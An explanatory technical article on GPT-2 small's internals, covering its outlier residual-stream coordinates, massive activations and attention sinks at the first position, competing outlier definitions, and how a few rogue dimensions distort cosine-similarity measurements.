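# Rogue dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks in GPT-2 small

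## What is inside GPT-2 small, and what would a complete catalogue of it contain?

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It is tiny and weak by 2026 standards, but researchers still study it closely because anyone can download its weights and run it on a laptop.

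GPT-2 small keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token of text. Three positions in that list hold values far outside the range of the rest, especially at the first token. From the middle of the model onward, most of the attention (the operation that moves information between tokens) also goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers have not settled whether the extreme values and the attention pattern serve a function or are leftovers of training. The answer matters most to people who hope to explain a network completely.

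### From tokens to probabilities

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector of 768 numbers, the token embedding, and each of the 1,024 positions has another, the position embedding. For each token in the input, the model adds its token embedding to its position embedding. The sum is the starting state of that token's residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers that every later layer reads and adds to.

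Twelve blocks then work on the stream. Each has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, followed by an MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. The MLP computes 3,072 intermediate values, or neurons, passes each through a fixed nonlinear function and maps the results back to 768 numbers. The blocks are numbered 1 to 12 here (0 to 11 in the code), but the stream's coordinates keep the code's numbering, 0 to 767. The first slot is position 0 in some papers and position 1 in others, so "first position" is less ambiguous.

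Both parts add their output to the stream without overwriting anything. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this to write the final state as the sum of the embeddings and the contributions of every head and MLP. Because blocks only add to the stream, a very large number that one block writes stays there until a later block writes its opposite. At the end, the model compares the final vector with each of the 50,257 token embeddings and turns the scores into probabilities.

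Radford and colleagues reported 117 million parameters, but counting the weights gives about 124 million. The token embeddings account for 39 million of these and the blocks for 85 million.

### LayerNorm and attention

Neither part of a block works on the raw stream. A step known as LayerNorm stands at the entrance to each, with one more after the last block. For a vector x whose 768 coordinates have mean μ and standard deviation σ, coordinate c of the output is

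LN(x)_c = g_c · (x_c − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b_c

Each coordinate c has its own learned gain g_c and bias b_c. The constant ε is 0.00001 and only prevents division by zero.

Before the gain and bias, LayerNorm's output always has length √768, or about 27.7, whatever the length of the input. LayerNorm discards the input's size and keeps its proportions. If one coordinate is in the thousands and the rest are close to zero, normalisation puts that coordinate near 27.7 and the other 767 near −0.04. The layer that reads the result therefore gets almost the same input whatever the small coordinates held.

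Each block has 12 attention heads, which makes 144 in the model. A head turns the normalised vector n_i of each token into a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long:

q_i = n_i W_Q + b_Q,  k_j = n_j W_K + b_K,  v_j = n_j W_V + b_V

The score between token i, which collects information, and token j, which supplies it, is the dot product of query and key, scaled down:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √64

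The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum of exp(s_im) over all m ≤ i)

The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream of token i.

Ferrando and colleagues leave the biases out of their version, following recent models such as Llama that have none. For GPT-2 that omission hides something. Multiply out the score and there are four terms:

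(n_i W_Q)·(n_j W_K) + (n_i W_Q)·b_K + b_Q·(n_j W_K) + b_Q·b_K

The second and fourth terms do not involve j. They add the same amount to all of token i's scores, and softmax cancels any such constant, so the key bias has no effect on the attention weights. The query bias does affect them, because its remaining term, b_Q·(n_j W_K), depends on j alone. This term adds the same amount to token j's score whichever token is attending to it. A token whose key aligns with b_Q will therefore draw attention from everywhere, which is a large part of why the first position receives so much attention.

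Softmax weights are all positive and sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. If all scores are equal, the 500th token of a text puts 0.2% of its attention on each of the 500 tokens it can see, and the head outputs the average of their values. For one token to receive 90% of the attention, its score must be about 8.4 higher than the other 499.

The condition m ≤ i in the formula is the causal mask. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the model's task is to predict the next token. The first position is therefore the only one that every token can attend to. The first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of exactly one in all 144 heads. Its stream depends only on that token, so two texts that start with the same token have identical vectors at the first position in every block, however they continue.

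Many newer models are trained with a special start token at the beginning of every input, so a special role for the first position would be less surprising in them. GPT-2 was not trained that way, according to a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models. The tutorial still recommends adding a start token, because GPT-2 treats its first token "weirdly" and behaves more stably when that token is a dummy. TransformerLens adds one by default, even for models trained without it, because heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* also lists a start token for GPT-2 (number 50256), but this is a library setting and not evidence of how the model was trained. Some published measurements on GPT-2 small were made with a start token in the first position and others with an ordinary word, which is worth checking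 before comparing figures.

### Why no coordinate ought to stand out

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) gives a good theoretical reason to expect the 768 coordinates to look alike. Everything that reads from or writes to the stream does so through a matrix. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation R of the 768-dimensional space, the stream holds xR where it used to hold x. If we also multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by the inverse rotation, R⁻¹, a layer that used to compute xW now computes xR·R⁻¹W, which equals xW. The rotation therefore changes the stream's coordinates without changing any of the model's outputs.

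So coordinate 5 is one direction among infinitely many, and nothing in this wiring makes it special. A privileged basis is a set of axes that behave differently from random directions. The neurons inside an MLP have one, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, because the fixed curve acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result. The residual stream should not have one. Elhage and colleagues reason that if the model's directions were unrelated to the axes, a strong signal would spread over all the coordinates, with roughly 1/√768 of its size (under 4%) on each.

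LayerNorm weakens the argument slightly. Subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Dividing by the standard deviation favours no direction, since it depends only on the length of the centred vector. The gains are the main exception because they scale each coordinate separately, which the model cannot do along any other set of axes.

Even this exception can be removed without changing the model's outputs. A gain followed by a matrix is equivalent to a single matrix, so one can fold the gains into the next weights. One can also subtract the mean from everything before it is written to the stream. TransformerLens offers both changes as options when it loads GPT-2 small. With both applied, the forward pass treats no axis differently from the others. If single coordinates still stand out, the cause is probably in how the weights were trained, and experiments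 by Elhage and colleagues provisionally suggest that it is the optimizer.

### Three anomalies that are easy to confuse

Stick out they do, and the literature has three names for what researchers see.

A rogue dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance over many tokens is so large that it dominates measures of similarity between vectors.

A massive activation is a value at one token and one coordinate that is orders of magnitude larger than typical values. In GPT-2 small, massive activations occur mainly at the first token position.

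An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. *The Curious Case of the BOS Token* recounts how Xiao and others came across sinks while adapting models to very long inputs. Performance collapsed once the first few positions dropped out of the model's memory.

Rogue dimensions and massive activations concern numbers in the stream, while attention sinks concern attention weights, which a head computes from the stream after applying LayerNorm and two more matrices. One can occur without another. A coordinate with a moderately high value for every token is rogue but contains no massive activations. A single massive value at the first position can make a coordinate look rogue in a sample that includes first positions but not in one that excludes them. The softmax formula doesn't require a huge number in the stream for a position to become a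 sink; a key that aligns with the query bias would be enough. In GPT-2 small all three occur at the first position, so people often confuse them and cite evidence about one as evidence about another.

### The complete catalogue

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand neural networks by taking them apart. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) says its full ambition is to "completely specify a neural network's computation", possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does and validating the description.

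A complete catalogue of GPT-2 small would consist mostly of features and circuits rather than the components in its architecture diagram. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the residual stream. A circuit is a set of weights through which some features produce others. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions (superposition), so nobody can list the features by inspecting the stream's 768 axes one by one.

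The reason for wanting a complete catalogue is that testing cannot rule out a behaviour entirely. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) starts from claims such as "a model will never lie", which are about everything a model might do and not about its average behaviour on a test set. Nobody can try every input, since GPT-2 small accepts about 10^4814 different texts of full length. But it has only 144 heads, 36,864 neurons and an unknown but presumably manageable number of features. Olah suggests that a complete set of features might give "a hook to enumerate over". One could go through the list and establish that no feature on it produces the feared behaviour. Any model that has learned from human writing will represent lying somehow, so the aim would be to show that features for deception play no part in the circuits that determine what the model itself does.

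Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative. The essay refers to an earlier paper on toy models, whose strategy section contains the original and fuller statement.

Charbel-Raphaël (2023) attributes the label "enumerative safety" to Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, and in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* calls the strategy "doomed from the start". The main objection is that danger does not lie in single features. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns, and harmless features can combine into a harmful system. Richard Ngo replied under the post that this is the wrong way to judge young science, because its uses are hard to foresee before the breakthroughs.

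Charbel-Raphaël later conceded that sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal states into a long list of candidate features, had worked better than the post assumed. But they reconstruct the original states imperfectly, and a list drawn from ordinary text could miss a behaviour that only a rare trigger produces. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a large catalogue of features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, lists features for deception, sycophancy and unsafe code that influence what the model writes. It includes an explicit warning that these findings do not yet show the features to be useful for safety.

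Enthusiasm for the full programme has since cooled. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda described sparse autoencoders as a big bet that had not lived up to initial expectations, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes researchers giving up hope of one technique that explains everything. An unexplained anomaly is still a serious problem by the standard of full enumeration. Someone who wants a useful lie detector can filter out a few strange numbers at the first token, but someone who wants to say "no part of this network does X" needs a catalogue entry for every part. The parts without an entry include the largest values in the model and the position that receives most of the attention in later layers.

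Because of the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so the huge values there cannot store anything about the rest of the text. But the text can change how much attention each later token gives to the first position, and therefore how much is left for other positions. A catalogue would have to explain what sets that amount. It would also need an entry for the values themselves, which would either describe what they do or show that a model can behave the same without them.

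## Which coordinates are extreme, how large are they and at which tokens?

The coordinates with extreme values at the first position are 138, 378 and 447. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) find them by taking the mean of the absolute values in a vector of 768 numbers and keeping every coordinate whose absolute value is at least three standard deviations above that mean. Only these three pass, and each is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

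The rule uses the first position's effective positional encoding, which is the position embedding plus the output of the first block's MLP when the MLP receives that embedding alone. This vector includes no token embedding or attention output, so it isn't the residual stream of any real text. The rule therefore finds coordinates that are already large at the very start of the network because of position. Coordinate 447, which the rule finds, is also extreme in measurements of the residual stream itself, where it has the largest value at the first position in the middle blocks.

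Three of the 768 coordinates cannot all lie much more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. When each coordinate's distance from the mean is measured in standard deviations, the squared distances always add up to 768. Three coordinates beyond 15 account for at least 675 of that total, which leaves at most 93 for the other 765. Any two of the three account for at least 450, which leaves at most 318 for the third, so none can be further out than about 17.8. All three are therefore about equally far from the mean.

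### How large the values are, block by block

At the first position, coordinate 447 is still modest after two blocks. The third block's MLP then adds almost all of the value, which reaches about 3,000. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) plots the three largest values after every layer for several model families, including GPT-2. These values usually appear abruptly in the early layers, plateau for many layers and disappear in the last. For GPT-2, the paper also cites *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) for values of up to 3,000 in the penultimate layer, so the plateau lasts until block 11.

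Values at other positions are typically about a hundred times smaller, in the tens rather than the thousands, and they grow more gradually. For an ordinary token, the standard deviation across the 768 coordinates rises from about 2 after block 1 to nearly 16 after block 12. At the first position, a single coordinate at 3,000 would give a standard deviation of 108 even if all the others were zero.

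The massive values are gone after block 12, so that block must add roughly their opposite. Although it receives only the normalised vector, it can do this with a fixed correction, because the first-position vector barely changes from text to text. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between first-position vectors in layers 2 to 11, regardless of which tokens they belong to.

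Some published figures for "layer 12" also include the effect of the final LayerNorm. Timkey and van Schijndel used the Hugging Face library, which returns GPT-2's last vector only after the final LayerNorm. Their vectors up to layer 11 come straight from the residual stream. Three coordinates contribute almost equally to average cosine similarity at layer 11 (about 27% each), while one coordinate contributes 76% at layer 12. Part of that difference may come from the final LayerNorm's gains rather than from block 12.

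The end-of-text token, which marks the boundary between documents, is a partial exception to the rule that only the first position is unusual. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes replacing the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each token with a fixed constant. This works because the standard deviation varies little between ordinary tokens, but it is much larger at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, so these needed a second constant. The first position needed it at every LayerNorm, while end-of-text tokens needed it only where LayerNorm feeds the attention values. A follow-up on larger GPT-2 models, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), also excludes both when it computes a typical standard deviation.

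Sun and colleagues, however, list GPT-2 among the models with massive activations only at the first token. The two results are compatible because ordinary test sentences contain no end-of-text tokens, and a larger standard deviation at such a token does not show that coordinate 447 reaches the thousands there. Sun and colleagues ran their main experiments without a special start token, so an ordinary first word is enough to produce huge values at the first position.

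### One token or every token

Besides the values that become very large at a single position, GPT-2 small has coordinates with a moderate offset at nearly every token. Conjecture's survey *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) contains an animation of the first 64 coordinates at the first 64 tokens of a text, block by block. Two coordinates stand out across tokens and blocks, one consistently positive and the other consistently negative.

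The animation stops at coordinate 63, so the two unusual coordinates it shows can't be 138, 378 or 447. GPT-2 small therefore has at least five unusual coordinates, and "the three outlier dimensions" are not a full list.

Many offsets are already present before the first block. Some coordinates of GPT-2's token embeddings vary unusually little from token to token and have averages over the vocabulary that are far from zero, whereas in a random table each coordinate would average about zero. Most of these are also coordinates where the position embeddings vary strongly, so the model seems to keep word identity partly out of the space it uses for position. It is unclear why the token embeddings have a non-zero average there instead of staying near zero.

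The two patterns can occur in the same coordinate. Coordinate 447 becomes extremely large at the first position, but the MLPs also increase it at later positions because they apply the same weights at every position. Coordinate 138 has an extreme value in the first position's encoding and an off-centre average across the vocabulary.

This overlap can make averages misleading. If a coordinate is 3,000 at the first position and 30 everywhere else, then across whole texts of 128 tokens, the length that Timkey and van Schijndel used, its mean is 53 and its standard deviation is about 261. Without the first positions, the mean is 30 and the standard deviation is zero, so all the variation comes from the first position. Timkey and van Schijndel deal with this by plotting first positions, full stops and all other tokens separately. The distributions often have two clear peaks, one of which belongs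 to a particular position or kind of token.

### Competing definitions

Researchers have defined outliers in several ways that select different things. Tim Dettmers and colleagues encountered outliers in 2022 while compressing large models to 8-bit arithmetic, where a few huge numbers ruin the precision of the rest. Elhage and colleagues, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, use Dettmers's initial definition, which counts any single value in the residual stream with a magnitude above 6. Dettmers's fuller definition applies to whole coordinates and requires large values at many tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, also look for coordinates that are extreme on most inputs, but only in the last layer.

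| Definition | What counts | Pattern it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Dettmers, initial | A single value above 6 in size | Both patterns, plus ordinary values in late blocks |
| Dettmers, full, as applied by Sun and colleagues | A coordinate above 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts | Offsets at many tokens |
| Sun and colleagues | A single value above 100 and at least or around 1,000 times the median | Explosions at the first position |
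| Ran-Milo and colleagues | An entry three standard deviations above the mean absolute value of one vector | Extreme entries at whichever position the vector describes |
| Macocco and colleagues | A coordinate whose median is among the top 1% of absolute values in its layer | Offsets on at least half of all inputs |

A fixed threshold of 6 works badly in GPT-2 small because the spread of values grows with depth. After block 1, an ordinary token's values have a standard deviation of about 2, so a magnitude of 6 is rare. After block 12, the standard deviation is near 16, and about 70% of the values would exceed 6 in magnitude if they were normally distributed. The true share is probably lower because a few offset coordinates inflate the standard deviation, but the threshold no longer separates extreme values from ordinary ones.

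In any text longer than 16 tokens, the requirement about 6% of tokens excludes a coordinate that is extreme only at the first position, however large it gets, because one token is less than 6% of the text. Macocco and colleagues also exclude the first position, because they measure only the last token of a 100-word passage. The criterion of Sun and colleagues can include a coordinate that is extreme at only one token, but it excludes an offset of 30 at every token. That criterion is relative as well as absolute, so a value that stays at 3,000 becomes less extreme as the ordinary values around it grow from block to block.

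Sun and colleagues checked whether their definition and Dettmers's fuller one overlap. They found 10 coordinates with broad offsets in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. This is good evidence that the phenomena are distinct, but it doesn't establish that they separate as cleanly in GPT-2 small, where coordinates 138 and 447 show signs of both.

### Coordinate 138 and word frequency

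A constant offset carries no information about a text because it is the same for every text, though it can still affect the output, as any bias term does. Coordinate 138 varies across the vocabulary more than most coordinates, so it could carry information.

Coordinate 138 of the token embedding tends to be higher for more common tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer built its vocabulary by adding common tokens first, and the coordinate is higher for entries near the start of the list. Token counts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, show the same trend. The exceptions include fragments of curly quotation marks and the names of dragons from a mobile game, *Puzzle & Dragons*, perhaps because OpenWebText differs from the original data in what it contains or how it was cleaned.

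In many blocks, the LayerNorm before the MLP has a far larger gain on coordinate 138 than on the others, so the MLP receives an amplified copy of something like the current token's frequency. Unlike most coordinates with an off-centre average, 138 barely varies across the position embeddings, which is consistent with it having a separate function.

A frequency coordinate could also shape the output directly, through the final comparison of the normalised vector y with each token's embedding E_t:

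score(t) = sum over c of y_c · E_t,c

Coordinate 138 adds y_138 · E_t,138 to the output score of token t. If y_138 had about the same positive value in every context, it would always raise the scores of common tokens relative to rare ones. GPT-2 has no separate bias on its output scores, so something in the vector has to make common tokens such as "the" generally more likely than rare ones, and coordinate 138 is a natural candidate.

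Common tokens also have shorter embedding vectors, and the direction of the average embedding seems to track token frequency too. All three measures correlate with one another, so we cannot determine from a correlation which of them the model uses.

Conjecture found similar outliers in LayerNorm's learned parameters in GPT-2 medium and suggested that they might be connected to the offsets in the residual stream. Conjecture did not determine what the offsets do. They might act as a large bias, serve as spare coordinates where the model writes values it does not need, take part in the computation, or be a numerical by-product of the architecture.

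Other models provide better evidence that a single outlier coordinate can hold useful information. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) tests how well a language task can be solved by checking whether one coordinate is above or below a threshold. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, BERT's largest outlier coordinate did 22.26% worse than the full vector, while the fifth largest did only 0.56% worse. Coordinates with more variance generally did better. BERT reads text in both directions, without a causal mask, so these results provide little evidence about GPT-2's first position.

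### Frequent words in newer models

Macocco and colleagues give the most detailed account of what offset coordinates do at the output. They tested eight newer and much larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but not GPT-2. They took 50,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fed the first 100 words of each passage to a model and compared its prediction for the next token with the real one. Then they set the last layer's outlier coordinates to zero and repeated the test.

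In Pythia-12b, 36 of the 5,120 coordinates met the definition of an outlier. Zeroing them cut accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing equally many random coordinates never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Zeroing the outliers also made the predictions more varied, with 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. When only the outliers were kept, accuracy fell to 4.7% and the model predicted just 195 different tokens, with "the" predicted for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

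The outliers behave much like a constant preference for common words. They add about 5 to the score of "the" even in contexts where Pythia predicts "States". In those contexts, the other 5,084 coordinates add enough to the score of "States" to raise it above that of "the".

During training, Pythia learned to favour common words before it had specialised coordinates for doing so. After 500 steps it already overused words such as "the" and "and", although it had only one outlier coordinate. Outliers became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them clearly reduced accuracy only after that.

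The pattern does not hold everywhere. Five of the eight models follow it, and the other three deviate in different ways:

| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Same matrix for input and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | No |
| Mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | No |
| Llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | No |
| OLMo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | No |
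| Qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | No |
| Stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | No |
| Gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | Yes |
| OPT-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | Yes |

Stable-12b performs worse without its outliers, though they do not favour any particular common word. Removing the outliers makes almost no difference in Gemma-9b and OPT-13b, the only models in the set that, like GPT-2, use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them. These are only two models, and they differ from the rest in other ways, including having fewer outliers, but the result is a reason not to assume that GPT-2 small behaves like most of the models.

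In most of the eight models, most of the last-layer outliers become outliers only towards the end of the network, whereas GPT-2 small's offsets are present throughout the network. Macocco and colleagues also found no massive activations in the last layer of any of their models, so their results are about offsets and do not explain the values of 3,000 at GPT-2's first position.

A model more similar to GPT-2 small does have a coordinate for token frequency. It has 768 coordinates and uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but it has 11 blocks, no biases in its linear layers and a separate output matrix. After 600 training steps, a final vector with all its weight on coordinate 275 gives predictions that approximately match the overall frequency of each token. Coordinates 360 and 573 also contribute to this signal. A vector fitted to reproduce the frequencies has most of its weight on these three coordinates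 and reaches a loss of 7.73. A perfect match would give a loss of 7.66, and equal probabilities for every token would give 10.8.

The model can also use coordinate 275 to represent uncertainty. An MLP neuron that responds to an ambiguous context can make the coordinate more negative, which moves the prediction towards plain word frequencies, and a neuron that responds to a specific fact can push it the other way. The coordinate would then carry information about the context, which Pythia's nearly constant outliers mostly do not. But GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding and has many biases, so its training may have found another solution.

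The closest evidence from GPT-2 itself is an experiment by Timkey and van Schijndel, who set each coordinate of the last four layers to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia. At the final layer, the three coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had a negligible influence compared with the rest. These may not be coordinates 138, 378 and 447, because the final LayerNorm changes the ranking. The result is evidence against a large frequency bonus that depends on any one of the three dominant coordinates. The role of coordinate 138 remains unsettled because the experiment measured how much the predictions changed, not whether they moved away from common words.

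## How do a few coordinates distort cosine similarity?

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two vectors inside a language model. It divides their dot product by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers use it to test whether a model treats two words as related. This test works only if unrelated words score low.

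Even unrelated words have high cosine similarity in GPT-2 small. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, ran sentences from a series of semantic similarity tests through the model and compared randomly chosen words from different sentences. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply until any two words looked almost identical in layer 12. This average is called the layer's anisotropy, and it would be zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone.

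Ethayarajh also compared occurrences of the same word in different sentences, subtracting the layer's anisotropy as a baseline. In GPT-2's last layer, two occurrences of one word were hardly more similar than two random words. Ethayarajh concluded that the last layer's vectors depend almost entirely on context. But random words in that layer already have an average cosine similarity near 1, so no pair can score much higher, and a small margin over the baseline is weak evidence for this conclusion.

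### One term per coordinate

A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so cosine similarity is one too. Timkey and van Schijndel use this to split the similarity of two vectors u and v into 768 terms:

cos(u, v) = sum over i of u_i · v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Term i in the cosine similarity sum is the contribution of coordinate i. Averaged over many random pairs of vectors, these contributions add up exactly to the layer's anisotropy. If the anisotropy were spread evenly across all 768 coordinates, each would contribute about 0.13% of the total.

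A single large, constant coordinate can give unrelated vectors a high cosine similarity. Suppose that 767 coordinates vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, while the last one is always 50. For two unrelated vectors, the products of the first 767 coordinates roughly cancel, and the last coordinate adds 50² = 2,500 to the dot product. Each vector has a squared length of about 2,500 + 767 = 3,267, so their cosine similarity is about 2,500/3,267, or 0.77.

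Subtracting each coordinate's mean over the sample and dividing by its standard deviation, which is called standardising, removes the problem. Subtracting the mean sets the constant coordinate to zero (its standard deviation is zero, so we skip the division), and the average similarity of unrelated vectors falls to zero.

The constant also compresses real differences. If two related vectors have a similarity of 0.5 on the 767 ordinary coordinates, their total similarity is about 0.88. Subtracting the baseline of 0.77, as Ethayarajh did, leaves 0.12 instead of 0.5. The pairs still rank in the same order, because the constant adds the same amount to every dot product.

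A coordinate that varies distorts cosine similarity more than a constant one. If the last coordinate were +50 for half of the vectors and −50 for the rest, unrelated pairs would score either 0.77 or −0.77, depending only on whether the signs matched. The average would be zero, so the space would appear isotropic, even though one coordinate would determine almost every score. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore tested separately which coordinates produce the high average and which make some pairs score higher than others.

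### The results for GPT-2

They took about 85,000 tokens from random Wikipedia articles, in passages of 128 tokens, and compared 500,000 random pairs. For the second test, they deleted the three coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity from every vector, recomputed the similarities and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the original similarities that the other 765 coordinates can explain. They repeated this test for Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between two vectors), deleting the three coordinates with the highest variance.

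| After block | Average cosine similarity | Shares of the three largest contributors | r² for cosine without three coordinates | r² for Euclidean distance without three coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 0.484 | 0.054, 0.051, 0.051 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.319, 0.205, 0.149 | 0.899 | 0.783 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.294, 0.264, 0.145 | 0.849 | 0.257 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 0.351, 0.237, 0.148 | 0.684 | 0.090 |
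| 8 | 0.461 | 0.376, 0.156, 0.141 | 0.797 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.466 | 0.364, 0.190, 0.157 | 0.490 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.326, 0.257, 0.207 | 0.428 | 0.022 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 0.275, 0.269, 0.265 | 0.352 | 0.974 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 0.763, 0.131, 0.078 | 0.232 | 0.333 |

After block 11, three coordinates account for 81% of the average cosine similarity of 0.640. After block 12, they account for 97% of an average of 0.885, and the other 765 coordinates contribute only 0.025. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artifact of a few rogue dimensions and not a property of the whole space. Their figures support this well for the later layers but not for the embeddings, where the average is already 0.484 and the top three coordinates account for only 16% of it.

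The r² columns show that these coordinates also largely determine which pairs look similar. After block 12, similarity on the other 765 coordinates explains only 23% of the variation in the full measure, so a ranking of word pairs by cosine similarity in that layer depends mostly on three coordinates.

Deleting a single coordinate has far less effect than deleting all three. After block 11, r² is 0.967 without the largest contributor and 0.352 without all three. The three coordinates probably take extreme values at the same tokens, so when one is deleted, the others still distort cosine similarity in much the same way.

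Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's comparison without the few coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity. Occurrences of the same word were then clearly more similar than random words in every layer. The last layer therefore does retain word identity, although this wasn't visible in the raw cosine similarities.

Rogue dimensions may explain another of Ethayarajh's results. Ethayarajh built one vector per word from the first principal component of its occurrences, the direction in which they vary most. On WordSim353, a set of word pairs with human similarity ratings, these vectors scored 0.113 for GPT-2's last layer, against 0.339 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. If one coordinate has most of the variance, the first principal component points almost entirely along that coordinate.

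### What first-position tokens do to a sample

Three coordinates dominate Euclidean distance in the middle of the network, and the timing suggests that the first position is the cause. After block 2, the other 765 coordinates still explain 78% of the variation in distances. They explain 26% after block 3, whose MLP writes the value of about 3,000 into coordinate 447, and less than 1% after blocks 8 and 9.

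One token in 128 in this sample is in first position, so about 1.6% of random pairs contain exactly one first-position token. If these pairs are 3,000 apart, while ordinary pairs are about 300 apart with a standard deviation of 50, the 1.6% produce about 98% of the variance in distance. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a few extreme pairs have less influence on it, which would explain why its r² declines more gradually.

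The recovery to 0.974 after block 11 is odd, since the massive values are still there. A fourth coordinate may also set first positions apart by then, so that deleting three no longer hides the difference.

The high average instead comes from the moderate offsets that some coordinates have at nearly every token, which are enough to keep unrelated words similar. Leaving out the first position would not make GPT-2 isotropic. First-position vectors have cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another, but Timkey and van Schijndel report that tokens at other positions still average 0.623 in layers 2 to 11. That figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where the average over the same layers is about 0.53. First positions are too rare to account for the gap, so the two calculations must have differed.

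First-position tokens can also distort corrections that standardise coordinates or subtract their means. If a coordinate has one first-position value of 3,000 and 127 zeros, its standard deviation is about 264. Dividing by that figure nearly erases the coordinate for ordinary tokens, because a real spread of 10 shrinks to less than 0.04. The same value raises the mean to about 23, so subtracting the mean moves every ordinary token to about −23. Computing means and standard deviations without the first positions avoids both effects.

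### Do predictions depend on the same coordinates?

Zeroing the last-layer coordinates that dominate similarity measures has a negligible effect on GPT-2's predictions, which suggests that the model doesn't rely mainly on those coordinates. If it did, the measures would be less misleading. Timkey and van Schijndel measured the change in predictions as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ.

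A plausible reason is that a large number in a coordinate that barely varies across the token embeddings adds about the same amount to every output score, and softmax cancels that shared amount. Such a coordinate can dominate cosine similarity and have almost no effect on the output.

Timkey and van Schijndel ablated a coordinate by setting its LayerNorm gain and bias to zero. This hides the coordinate from whatever reads the normalised vector, but its value stays in the residual stream and still enters the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by. At the first position, the massive value therefore still shrinks every other coordinate, so the ablation does not test the effect of removing that value from the residual stream.

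They also removed one coordinate at a time. The similarity results show that two of the three can make up for a missing one, and the same might be true of predictions. They tested only the last four layers. No attention follows the last block, so the result for that layer cannot show whether the extreme values help direct attention to the first position in earlier blocks.

### Corrections tested against human ratings

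If the coordinates that dominate similarity contribute little to predictions, correcting for them should reveal information that the model uses. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on 4,577 word pairs from four collections that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and checked how closely the model's similarities followed the human ratings.

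Standardising worked best and improved the match in every layer of GPT-2. The last layers then did about as well as the middle ones, or better. The late layers still contained information about word meaning, although earlier researchers had blamed their poor results on specialisation in next-token prediction.

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation helped most models but not GPT-2's last layer. The dominant coordinates there have very high variance as well as a mean far from zero, and subtracting the mean does not reduce variance.

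A third method, from Mu and Viswanath's *All-but-the-Top* (2017), subtracts the mean and then deletes the top principal components. The paper studied older models that give each word one fixed vector. The convention is to delete one component for every 100 coordinates, or seven for GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel tested the method on GPT-2's last layer and found no significant improvement in the match with human ratings, however many components they deleted.

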